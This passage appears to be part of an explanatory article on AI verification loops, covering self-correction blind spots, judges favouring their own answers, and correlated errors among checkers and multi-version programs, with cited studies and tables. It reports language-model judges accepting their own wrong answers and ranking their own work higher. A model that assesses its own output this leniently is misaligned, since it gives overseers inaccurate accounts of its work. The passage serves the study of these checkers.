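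Suppose the heater's specification sheet gives its rating as IPX0, the code for no protection against water, and the notice recommends the heater for bathrooms. If the model that wrote the notice also judges it, it might accept the claim because it doesn't know what IPX0 means. Or it might explain the code correctly to anyone who asked, but not apply that knowledge to its own text. It might also favour the notice because it resembles what it would write again. These causes predict different results when the developer changes the checker:

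| Change | The judge lacks the knowledge | The judge doesn't apply its knowledge to its own text | The judge favours answers like its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same model the draft as someone else's work | No improvement | Large improvement | Little improvement, as the draft still resembles its own |
| Use a different model that knows no more | No improvement | Large improvement | Improvement if the two models write differently |
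| Use a different model that knows more | Large improvement | Large improvement | Improvement if the two models write differently |
| Give the same model a table of the codes | Large improvement | Uncertain, as it already knew the code | Uncertain, as it may still favour the draft |

A checker can also miss errors without sharing a blind spot with the generator. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that some checkers accept nearly everything, regardless of who wrote it, and that a strong generator's errors can be too subtle for an unrelated checker to catch. A high false acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show that the two models share a blind spot.

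### The same error in the user's message and in the model's own turn

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled as coming from the user or the model. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used these labels to test whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the necessary knowledge or because they have it but don't use it. In one condition, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as "3" for 1 + 1, and the model replied to it. In the other, Tsui put the same words at the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue.

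If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer under each condition, the size of the blind spot is

$$1-\frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own turn, which gives a blind spot of 57%. If a model corrects an error in the user's message but not in its own turn, the failure can't be due to missing knowledge.

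Tsui tested 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning. The errors came from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake, and 448 harder solutions containing mistakes a language model had made on its own. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

| Material | Error in the model's own turn | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
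|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

"But" and "However" also worked, though less well on average. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. Developers can rarely use this trick with closed models, because most of them don't allow developers to write the beginning of the reply.

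Tsui traces the gap to training data. In several common collections of example conversations, the typical response contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", presumably because people prefer polished answers. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median response contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even on mathematics, although over 98% of the examples were about other subjects.

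Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B can run with or without extended reasoning, so it allows a direct comparison. Without reasoning, it recovered from errors in its own turn 4.5% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning on reasoning raised it to 89.4%. In current reasoning models, failure to apply knowledge to their own text is probably a smaller problem than the 64.5% average suggests.

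Tsui also found evidence of the effect inside two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their activations differed consistently depending on whether an error was in the user's message or in the model's own turn. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards the pattern for a user's message raised its recovery rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. Adding "Wait" also helped but produced little of this shift, so the two interventions work largely through different mechanisms.

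All these figures come from errors that Tsui injected into the model's turn. The model hadn't made those errors itself, so it often had the knowledge to avoid them. When Tsui collected errors that small models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Each percentage is based on 76 to 274 errors, with margins of about 3 to 5 percentage points.

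Tsui treats this range as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. It could also be slightly too high, since answering again gives a model another chance to get the question right. Either way, relabelling a real draft is likely to recover far fewer errors than the test with injected errors suggests. Missing knowledge could still explain most of the models' own errors.

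Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a related test on nine models. They planted a wrong claim in the model's written reasoning, then added a copy labelled as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. The copy made the models more likely to reject the claim explicitly. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, and was 23 to 93 percentage points with the most effective label. GPT-4o rejected 40% of the claims without a copy and 90% when the copy came from the user. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53% to 93%.

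Each combination had only 30 cases, and the copy not only changed the label but also singled out the claim containing the error. A real loop can do that only if it has already located the error. Chen and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-72B and found that singling out the claim without naming a source produced part of the increase, and the label produced the rest.

The copy made the models report more errors but didn't improve their final answers, because they had often already worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The extra reports would still be useful in a checker, which has to report errors. But relabelling doesn't make the checker robust, since an added instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed the models' resistance to errors from outside.

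*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its draft in a new session, where the draft appears as outside text. The paper suggests that this avoids the blind spot, but does not measure the blind spot directly. Many loops already do something similar by sending the draft to the checker in a separate call. This doesn't solve the whole problem, because models remain lenient towards their own answers even when nothing in the prompt identifies the author.

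### Self-checking, related models and unrelated models

If a model misses its own errors, the obvious remedy is to use a different model as the checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied how much this helps, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks. The tasks included mathematics, logic puzzles, general knowledge and specialised science. Their measure, verifier gain, compares the answers that the checker accepts with all the answers that the generator writes:

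$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}.$$

The first term, precision, is one minus the error rate that the resampling formula gives for accepted drafts. With the password judge, 94.8% of accepted answers were safe, compared with 78% of all answers, so the judge's gain would be 16.8 percentage points. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

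Lu and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts what happens in a loop by pairing each of 12 models with itself and with every other model, making 144 pairs. The generator answered each problem until the checker accepted an answer, up to ten attempts. If the checker rejected all ten, the program kept the last one. Pairs with a higher predicted gain also improved more in this test, and the match was closer with ten attempts than with three. A developer can therefore compare checkers without running the full loop, by having each judge one batch of answers whose correctness is already known.

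Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking answers from other models in the same family, such as another size of Qwen3, and most from checking answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

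The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. For checkers from a different family, the gain also fell as similarity increased.

This would happen if judges favoured answers like their own, but it could also happen if the models lacked the same knowledge. Two models that have learned the same false fact will write similar wrong answers and accept each other's. Differences between tasks suggest that knowledge matters. Gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. They were smaller for questions that depend on recalling facts, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the generator.

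Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain so little from checking themselves partly because they have already done so while writing. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The phrases don't prove that the models found any errors, so this remains a hypothesis.

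Even without bias, the comparison between families favours unrelated checkers, because a strong model checking other families' answers sees many from weaker models, which contain more errors to correct than its own. A checker can't raise accuracy by more than the generator's error rate. A perfect check gains only 5 points for a model that answers 95% of questions correctly, but 40 points for one that answers 60% correctly. The strong model's own errors may also be harder for any checker to spot. The results support using an unrelated checker, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from avoiding a shared blind spot.

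### Preference for a model's own answers

Current models rank their own answers higher than other models rank them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each ranked all eight models' answers to medical questions. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight favoured their own answers, including models whose answers ranked among the weakest.

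The judges may have preferred their own answers for reasons other than having written them. If a model's standard for a good medical answer includes listing every possible diagnosis, it will write answers that do this and rank such answers highly regardless of who wrote them. A model with false information about a drug may rank a correct answer below its own because the correct one contradicts that information.

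*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reproduced four earlier studies with an added control to separate favouritism from poor judgment. The researchers took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competing answer and measured how often the judge still voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the competing answer, and had the judge vote again. If the judge votes for both bad answers equally often, it can't tell good from bad on that question, and there is no sign that it favours itself.

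The results varied widely. The table compares the judge's votes for its own worse answer with its votes for another model's worse answer.

| Judge | Material | Votes for its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General requests | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | General requests | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
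| Gemma 2 9B | General requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

On average, the control explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. Poor judgment on difficult questions was therefore the main cause of the measured self-preference, although some judges did favour their own answers.

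Roytburg and colleagues mostly used models from 2024, and their judges chose between two answers instead of passing or failing one. The newer medical rankings lack the control that Roytburg and colleagues used. In a self-correction loop, hiding the author's name or rewording the draft might reduce favouritism, but neither will help a judge that doesn't know the right answer.

### Wrong answers about medical images

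*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models accept their own errors more readily. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, such as which organ an image shows or whether it contains an abnormality. Each model then judged its own answer in a fresh context, given the image, the question and the answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

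Phi-4-Multimodal, acting as the checker, missed some errors because it was too permissive. It judged two different answers to each of 255 questions, one at a time, and accepted both in 187 cases. When one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

Jin and colleagues tested whether models were especially lenient towards their own errors. They collected 20,394 wrong answers and had every model judge each one without being told which model had written it. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of judging one's own error, adjusting for how lenient each checker was in general and how convincing each generator's errors were. They expressed this effect as an odds ratio, where the odds of acceptance are the number of acceptances divided by the number of rejections.

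| Model | Odds of accepting its own errors, relative to other models' errors |
|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.17 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 |
| Lingshu 7B | 2.32 |

A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own wrong answers at the lowest of these ratios and 90% at the highest. The analysis adjusts for the checker's leniency and the generator's strength, so it is better evidence of shared blind spots than a comparison of average gains.

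The models also tended to favour their own correct answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their preference for their own answers was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger when those answers were wrong. Gemma 4, with a difference of 26 points, accounted for more than half of that average, and two of the six models showed a stronger preference for their own answers when they were correct. The smaller test is therefore only weak evidence that the models' extra leniency towards their own answers is specific to errors.

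Jin and colleagues tested whether seeing the proposed answer had swayed the checkers. They hid each wrong answer and had the same model answer the question again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a separate scoring, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. This suggests that the model has trouble reading the image or knowing what it shows, even when there is no proposed answer to sway it.

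In the next experiment, a model answered a question, a fresh copy of the model checked the answer, and the generator received the verdict and explanation before answering again, for up to five turns. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them. Average accuracy over all questions fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, because revision also made some correct answers wrong.

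### A narrow test that could refute the answer

Jin and colleagues then tried to make the same models better at checking. Their method, MirageCheck, takes only the answers that the ordinary check has accepted and looks for one visible detail that would show each answer to be wrong.

In an invented example, the question is how many masses a scan shows, and the checker has accepted the answer "one". The model first answers the question again without seeing that answer, and this time it says "two". MirageCheck then has three steps, each in a fresh context:

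1. The model sees the two answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as "How many separate bright regions are visible, and where?"
2. The model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It reports two separate bright regions, one at the upper left and one at the lower right.
3. The model sees the report and the two answers in random order, without being told which one is under review. It chooses the answer that the report supports, which is "two", so the program withdraws its acceptance of "one".

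The second answer only shows which detail needs checking. The model then bases its verdict on what it observes in the image, without counting the second answer as a vote against the first.

The table compares MirageCheck with the ordinary check and with the best alternative tested, which has the model describe the relevant findings before it sees the proposed answer. The false rejection rates are calculated from the reported false acceptance rates and balanced accuracies.

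| | Ordinary check | Findings described first | MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 71.0% | 59.4% | 44.8% |
| Right answers rejected | 18.6% | 26.1% | 35.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.2% | 57.3% | 59.8% |

These are averages of the per-model results. Another table in the same paper implies a larger improvement, with false acceptances falling from 72.9% to 39.5%. In both cases the checker's judgment improved, because becoming stricter alone would not have raised its balanced accuracy. On one dataset, Jin and colleagues randomly withdrew as many acceptances as MirageCheck had withdrawn, and balanced accuracy fell slightly.

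MirageCheck is still a poor checker. If 41.2% of answers are right, as at the start of the loop experiment, the rates in the table imply that about 45% of the answers the ordinary check accepts would be right, compared with about 50% of those MirageCheck accepts. By Lu and colleagues' measure, the gain rises from about 3 points to 9. MirageCheck also averaged 9.2 model calls per answer on the two datasets where the researchers counted them.

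With MirageCheck in the five-turn loop, final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start, so MirageCheck prevented the loss of accuracy but hardly improved the answers. The share of initially wrong answers that the checker wrongly approved at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. For MedGemma, however, false approvals in the loop became more common on three of the five datasets.

A smaller experiment supports the idea that a checker needs evidence about the exact point in dispute. The researchers asked five models whether a marked region lay to the left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. The models returned a correct verdict in 48.3% of attempts when they received no coordinate for the region, 57.3% when they received the coordinate that settled the question, and 44.3% when they received the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant. They often failed even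 with the relevant coordinate, so missing information was only part of their difficulty.

These findings cover six open models on one kind of task, and the largest had about 8 billion parameters. Medical images also seem unusually hard to check. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images. The 71.0% rate is therefore a poor guide to how a large current model would check a written notice. The design of the repair may carry over more easily. For the heater notice, this would mean asking the model "What does the rating IPX0 mean?" in a separate call that doesn't include the notice, then comparing the answer with the claim about bathrooms. That would help only if the model had learned what the code means or could look it up.

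### Why stronger generators' errors are harder to detect

A better generator makes fewer errors, but a checker tends to miss a larger share of them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. A blind spot shared by the two Qwen models may have contributed to the lower figure, but nearly all the checkers, which came from several model families, were worse at detecting errors by stronger generators.

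Researchers attribute the difficulty of checking a strong model's work to the kinds of mistakes it makes. A weak model may contradict itself, get simple arithmetic wrong or stop without giving an answer, and a checker can notice these faults without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The solution reads well throughout, so the checker has to notice that a case is missing.

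To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check 98,782 wrong answers for the more obvious faults, which were less common in answers from stronger generators. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, the error depth hypothesis, after finding that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. Iyengar found the same trend using fixed tests of code, so the trend doesn't require the generator and the checker to be similar.

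Using a stronger checker doesn't always solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers of mathematics. When the generator was strong, the two performed similarly, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o's advantage also shrank on very easy problems, where both checkers recognised correct answers, and on very hard ones, where neither helped much.

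Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, which fails if they can't solve it. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o wrongly rejected a correct solution to one of the hardest problems, it relied on its own working, which contained a mistake. Gaps in a checker's knowledge can therefore lead it to reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones.

A good checker can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger generators because the weaker models' errors are easier to catch. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. A cheaper generator may therefore be worth considering, although the larger model was still more accurate.

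Training the generator on drafts that the checker has accepted can make the problem worse. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* points out that every wrongly accepted draft is then treated as a correct example, which teaches the generator to repeat the errors that the checker misses. The checker would report fewer violations over time, even if the real error rate had stopped falling.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing a checker on the generator's own errors, not on synthetic errors or those of other models. To do this, the shop would have a person find the false claims in a few hundred real notices, then count how many of those claims the judge accepts. Testing on notices with planted mistakes could give a much lower rate of missed errors, because the person planting them would probably not choose the mistakes that the generator tends to make.

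## What additional checkers add

If one judge passes too many bad drafts, a developer can add a second and return only the drafts that both accept. The second judge helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed.

### How independent checks multiply

Suppose the loop returns a draft only if all of $k$ checks accept it. As before, $p$ is the share of good drafts, and each check accepts a good draft with probability $b$ and a bad one with probability $a$. If the checks make their mistakes independently,

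$$\frac{\text{bad accepted}}{\text{good accepted}}=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^k.$$

Every check multiplies the ratio of bad drafts to good ones by the same factor, which is about 0.19 for the password judge. The share of unsafe answers would fall from 22% to 5.2% after one check, 1.0% after two and 0.2% after three.

Two checkers make independent mistakes on bad drafts if the second is no more likely to accept those the first accepted than those the first rejected. Competent checkers agree on most drafts even when their mistakes are independent, because they accept most good drafts and reject most bad ones. If the second checker repeats every mistake of the first, adding it changes nothing. Real checkers usually fall between these two cases. For instance, the panel in the password experiment caught a smaller share of the unsafe drafts than it would have if its checkers' mistakes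 had been independent.

### Errors that survive the first check

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, by Jiangang Han, models the cases in between. Each wrong draft has its own chance $\alpha$ of passing a check, which stays the same from one check to the next. A notice with the wrong wattage might have a 5% chance of passing, while one with a plausible invented noise figure might have a 90% chance.

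Assume for now that the checks never reject a right draft. All the right drafts, a share $p$ of the total, then pass every check. A wrong draft passes $k$ checks with probability $\alpha^k$, so the share of wrong drafts that pass is the average of $\alpha^k$ over all of them, written $m_k$. The share of right drafts among those that pass, or the reliability, is

$$R_k=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,m_k}.$$

If $\alpha$ is the same for every wrong draft, the checks are independent and $m_k = \alpha^k$. If $\alpha$ varies, later checks help less than the first.

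Suppose that of 1,000 wrong drafts, 750 have a 10% chance of passing each check and 250 have a 90% chance, so the average is 30%. The first check accepts 75 of the easy errors and 225 of the hard ones. Three quarters of the wrong drafts that reach the second check are hard cases, and it accepts 210 of the 300, or 70%. The third check accepts 183 of those 210. After five checks about 148 wrong drafts remain, while independent checks with a 30% false acceptance rate would have left about two. The acceptance rate rises because the earlier checks remove most of the errors the checker is good at catching, even though the checker itself hasn't changed.

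Han measures this effect by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong draft,

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)}{\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)},$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average false acceptance rate. The correlation is 0 if every error is equally easy to catch, and 1 if the checker always catches some errors and never catches the others. It is 0.57 in the invented example.

Han works through a milder case in which half the drafts are wrong, the average false acceptance rate is 30% and the correlation is 0.3. The values of $\alpha$ follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The last column, calculated from the same distribution, gives the share of remaining errors that each check catches.

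| Number of checks | Reliability if independent | Reliability in Han's model | Remaining errors caught by the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 70% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 49% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 26% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 14% |

After five checks, the share of wrong drafts among those accepted is about 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent. A developer who measured the checker once and extrapolated would expect to need four checks for 99% reliability, but in this model it takes 15. For 99.9%, the developer would expect to need six, but it takes about 65.

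### Errors that no check catches

The checker may miss some errors however many times it runs. For example, if it can't interpret the rating IPX0, it may approve the heater for bathrooms every time.

Let $q$ be the share of wrong drafts with $\alpha=1$. As the number of checks grows, $\alpha^k$ shrinks towards zero for all the other wrong drafts but stays at 1 for these, so $m_k$ approaches $q$. The reliability can't rise above

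$$R_\infty=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

Suppose 80% of drafts are right and the checker cannot detect 10% of the errors. Out of 1,000 drafts, 800 are right and 20 contain an error the checker cannot detect. Even with unlimited checks, those 820 drafts remain, and 97.6% of them are right. Raising that percentage requires a better generator or a checker that can detect some of the 20 remaining errors.

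The ceiling is hard to measure. Han simulated one checker that always accepted 10% of the errors and another that accepted each of those errors 97% of the time. With half the drafts wrong, the first has a ceiling of 91% and the second has none. The two produced almost the same data with five verdicts per draft, and telling them apart took about 50 verdicts per draft. The difference hardly matters for a loop with only a few checks, because an error with a 97% chance of passing each check still passes ten in a row 74% of the time.

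The correlation is much cheaper to estimate. The developer collects wrong drafts that the generator actually wrote and has the checker judge each one twice, with some randomness in its output. If $m_1$ is the share of verdicts that accept and $m_2$ the share of drafts accepted both times, then

$$\rho=\frac{m_2-m_1^2}{m_1(1-m_1)}.$$

If a checker accepts drafts 30% of the time and 15% of drafts pass it twice, the correlation between its two verdicts on a draft is about 0.29. A third or fourth call to that checker will then add less than you would expect from its error rate alone.

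Han has tested the model only on synthetic data. In one simulation of 4,000 wrong drafts with a true correlation of 0.30, the two-verdict method estimated 0.274. This confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether real generators' errors follow a beta distribution or how correlated they are. The model also assumes that a given draft is equally likely to fool every checker, which fits repeated calls to one language model better than a panel of different ones.

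### When false rejections make extra checks harmful

Real checkers also reject right drafts, and a draft that has to pass more checks has more chances to fail one. Let each right draft have its own chance $\beta$ of passing a check, and let $n_k$ be the average of $\beta^k$. The reliability becomes

$$R_k=\frac{p\,n_k}{p\,n_k+(1-p)\,m_k}.$$

In Han's example, half the drafts are wrong, and a check accepts on average 30% of wrong drafts and 67% of right ones. The two middle columns are calculated from the example's distributions.

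| Number of checks | Right drafts that pass all | Wrong drafts that pass all | Reliability | Reliability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 30.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 46.2% | 15.3% | 75.1% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 4.9% | 78.7% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 75.1% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% | almost 100% |

In this example, reliability peaks at five checks and then falls, and it is lower with twenty checks than with one. Only drafts that pass nearly every time can get through a long series of checks, and more of the wrong drafts than of the right ones pass that consistently. A checker that objects to unusual but correct wording could produce this pattern.

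As with a single check, writing a new draft after each rejection doesn't change the share of accepted drafts that are right, which remains $R_k$. The formula therefore doesn't support Han's suggestion that such a loop escapes the problem because a false rejection only requires an extra draft. Retrying ensures that the loop returns an answer, but this takes about nine drafts per answer with five checks and about 120 with twenty. A rule that tolerates one or two rejections would keep more right drafts, but also more wrong ones.

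### Separately written programs with the same faults

Engineers ran into correlated mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most versions give. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

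Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write, working alone, a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million inputs. Individually, the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

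About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They limited their conclusion to one small program and didn't claim that the method was useless.

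*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents, which used 23 models and five agent systems, wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the entrance test. Of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with 115 predicted. Most of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs from different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

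Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer in every possible group of three programs. Over half of all single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, the same number on which programs within each language failed together, because voting removed isolated faults but not the one these programs shared.

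### How alike different models' mistakes are

A model judge that checks an answer by solving the problem itself is like another version of the same program, and it will accept a wrong answer that matches its own.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models and reported that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same answer. The table shows how often this happened on multiple-choice questions.

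| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On HELM, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher between models from the same company, and about 5 points higher when one of the models was more accurate by one standard deviation. A developer who chooses the two best models from different companies may therefore get two checkers with much the same weaknesses. Part of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as sharing an error, and good models would share more errors of this kind.

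Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of $k$ judges is worth

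$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/\phi$, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% on these pairs and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two similar sets of questions. However, picking that judge in advance would require labelled examples. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

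All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A developer who assumed independence and built a loop to accept unanimous verdicts would let through hundreds of times as many errors as expected.

Choosing judges from different families only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Having the judges reason before answering made their errors more alike.

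Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the human majority isn't always wrong. This could inflate the correlation but doesn't fully explain it. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 1.99 votes on a separate test with definite right answers. Kohli tested only classification and choices between two answers. Judges may differ more when they check longer work against a checklist, where the leading models' errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%.

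### A second reviewer from another company

Two findings still support using an unrelated checker. Lu and colleagues measured larger gains when the checker came from another model family, and Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Even if a separate checker makes many of the same mistakes as the generator, the overlap may be smaller than when the generator checks its own drafts.

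Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Claude and three models from other companies then reviewed the work, with Claude in a new session without the original conversation.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
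| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| The same two and one by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 of 150 (58.0%) |

A second review by Claude found eight more errors, while a review by GPT-5.4 found 29 that Claude had missed. If the two models had found errors independently, they would together have found about 96. They found fewer, so both missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. The third model found almost no additional errors.

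The experiment doesn't show whether any benefit from adding GPT-5.4 comes from its being a different model from Claude or a better reviewer. On its own, GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude. On the 29 pieces where both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, those two reviews found 76 of 145 errors, while the mixed pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 found 82, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better a reviewer than Claude.

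The data have other weaknesses. Song, the only author, acknowledges that the records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions, with no raw output to check them against. Song discarded one set of 30 because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, and the remaining records are unverified. The table also shows a favourable combination of runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

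A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. The program relied partly on shared Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the run behind the table were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Because Claude's errors were planted, the result doesn't show how well either model catches the mistakes Claude makes unprompted.

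### New evidence, fresh contexts and repetition

No experiment compares all the ways of making a second check more independent. Across separate studies, the best-supported choice is a check that runs code or consults a source, followed by a model from another family, the same model in a fresh context, and a repeat of the same check. The gaps between the last three are small or uncertain.

Checking a draft with a program or against a document can reveal an error that every available model would accept as correct. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on long office tasks, such as preparing financial reports and spreadsheets. One model wrote ten drafts for each task and then checked them without reference answers.

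Agreement among the drafts was not a reliable sign that a value was right. On one set of tasks, 34% of the values that were the same in all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's drafts were wrong. Where the drafts differed, at least one had a right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

In the VeriHarness system, one copy of the model settles disagreements between drafts by consulting the source files and recalculating figures. Another looks for evidence against claims that all the drafts share, and a third uses both sets of findings to choose and revise a draft. In the paper's example, two drafts take a company's revenue from an outdated report and the other uses the final report, but all three give the wrong currency. The report's date is enough to settle the disagreement over revenue, but the currency error can be found only by checking the source.

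The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

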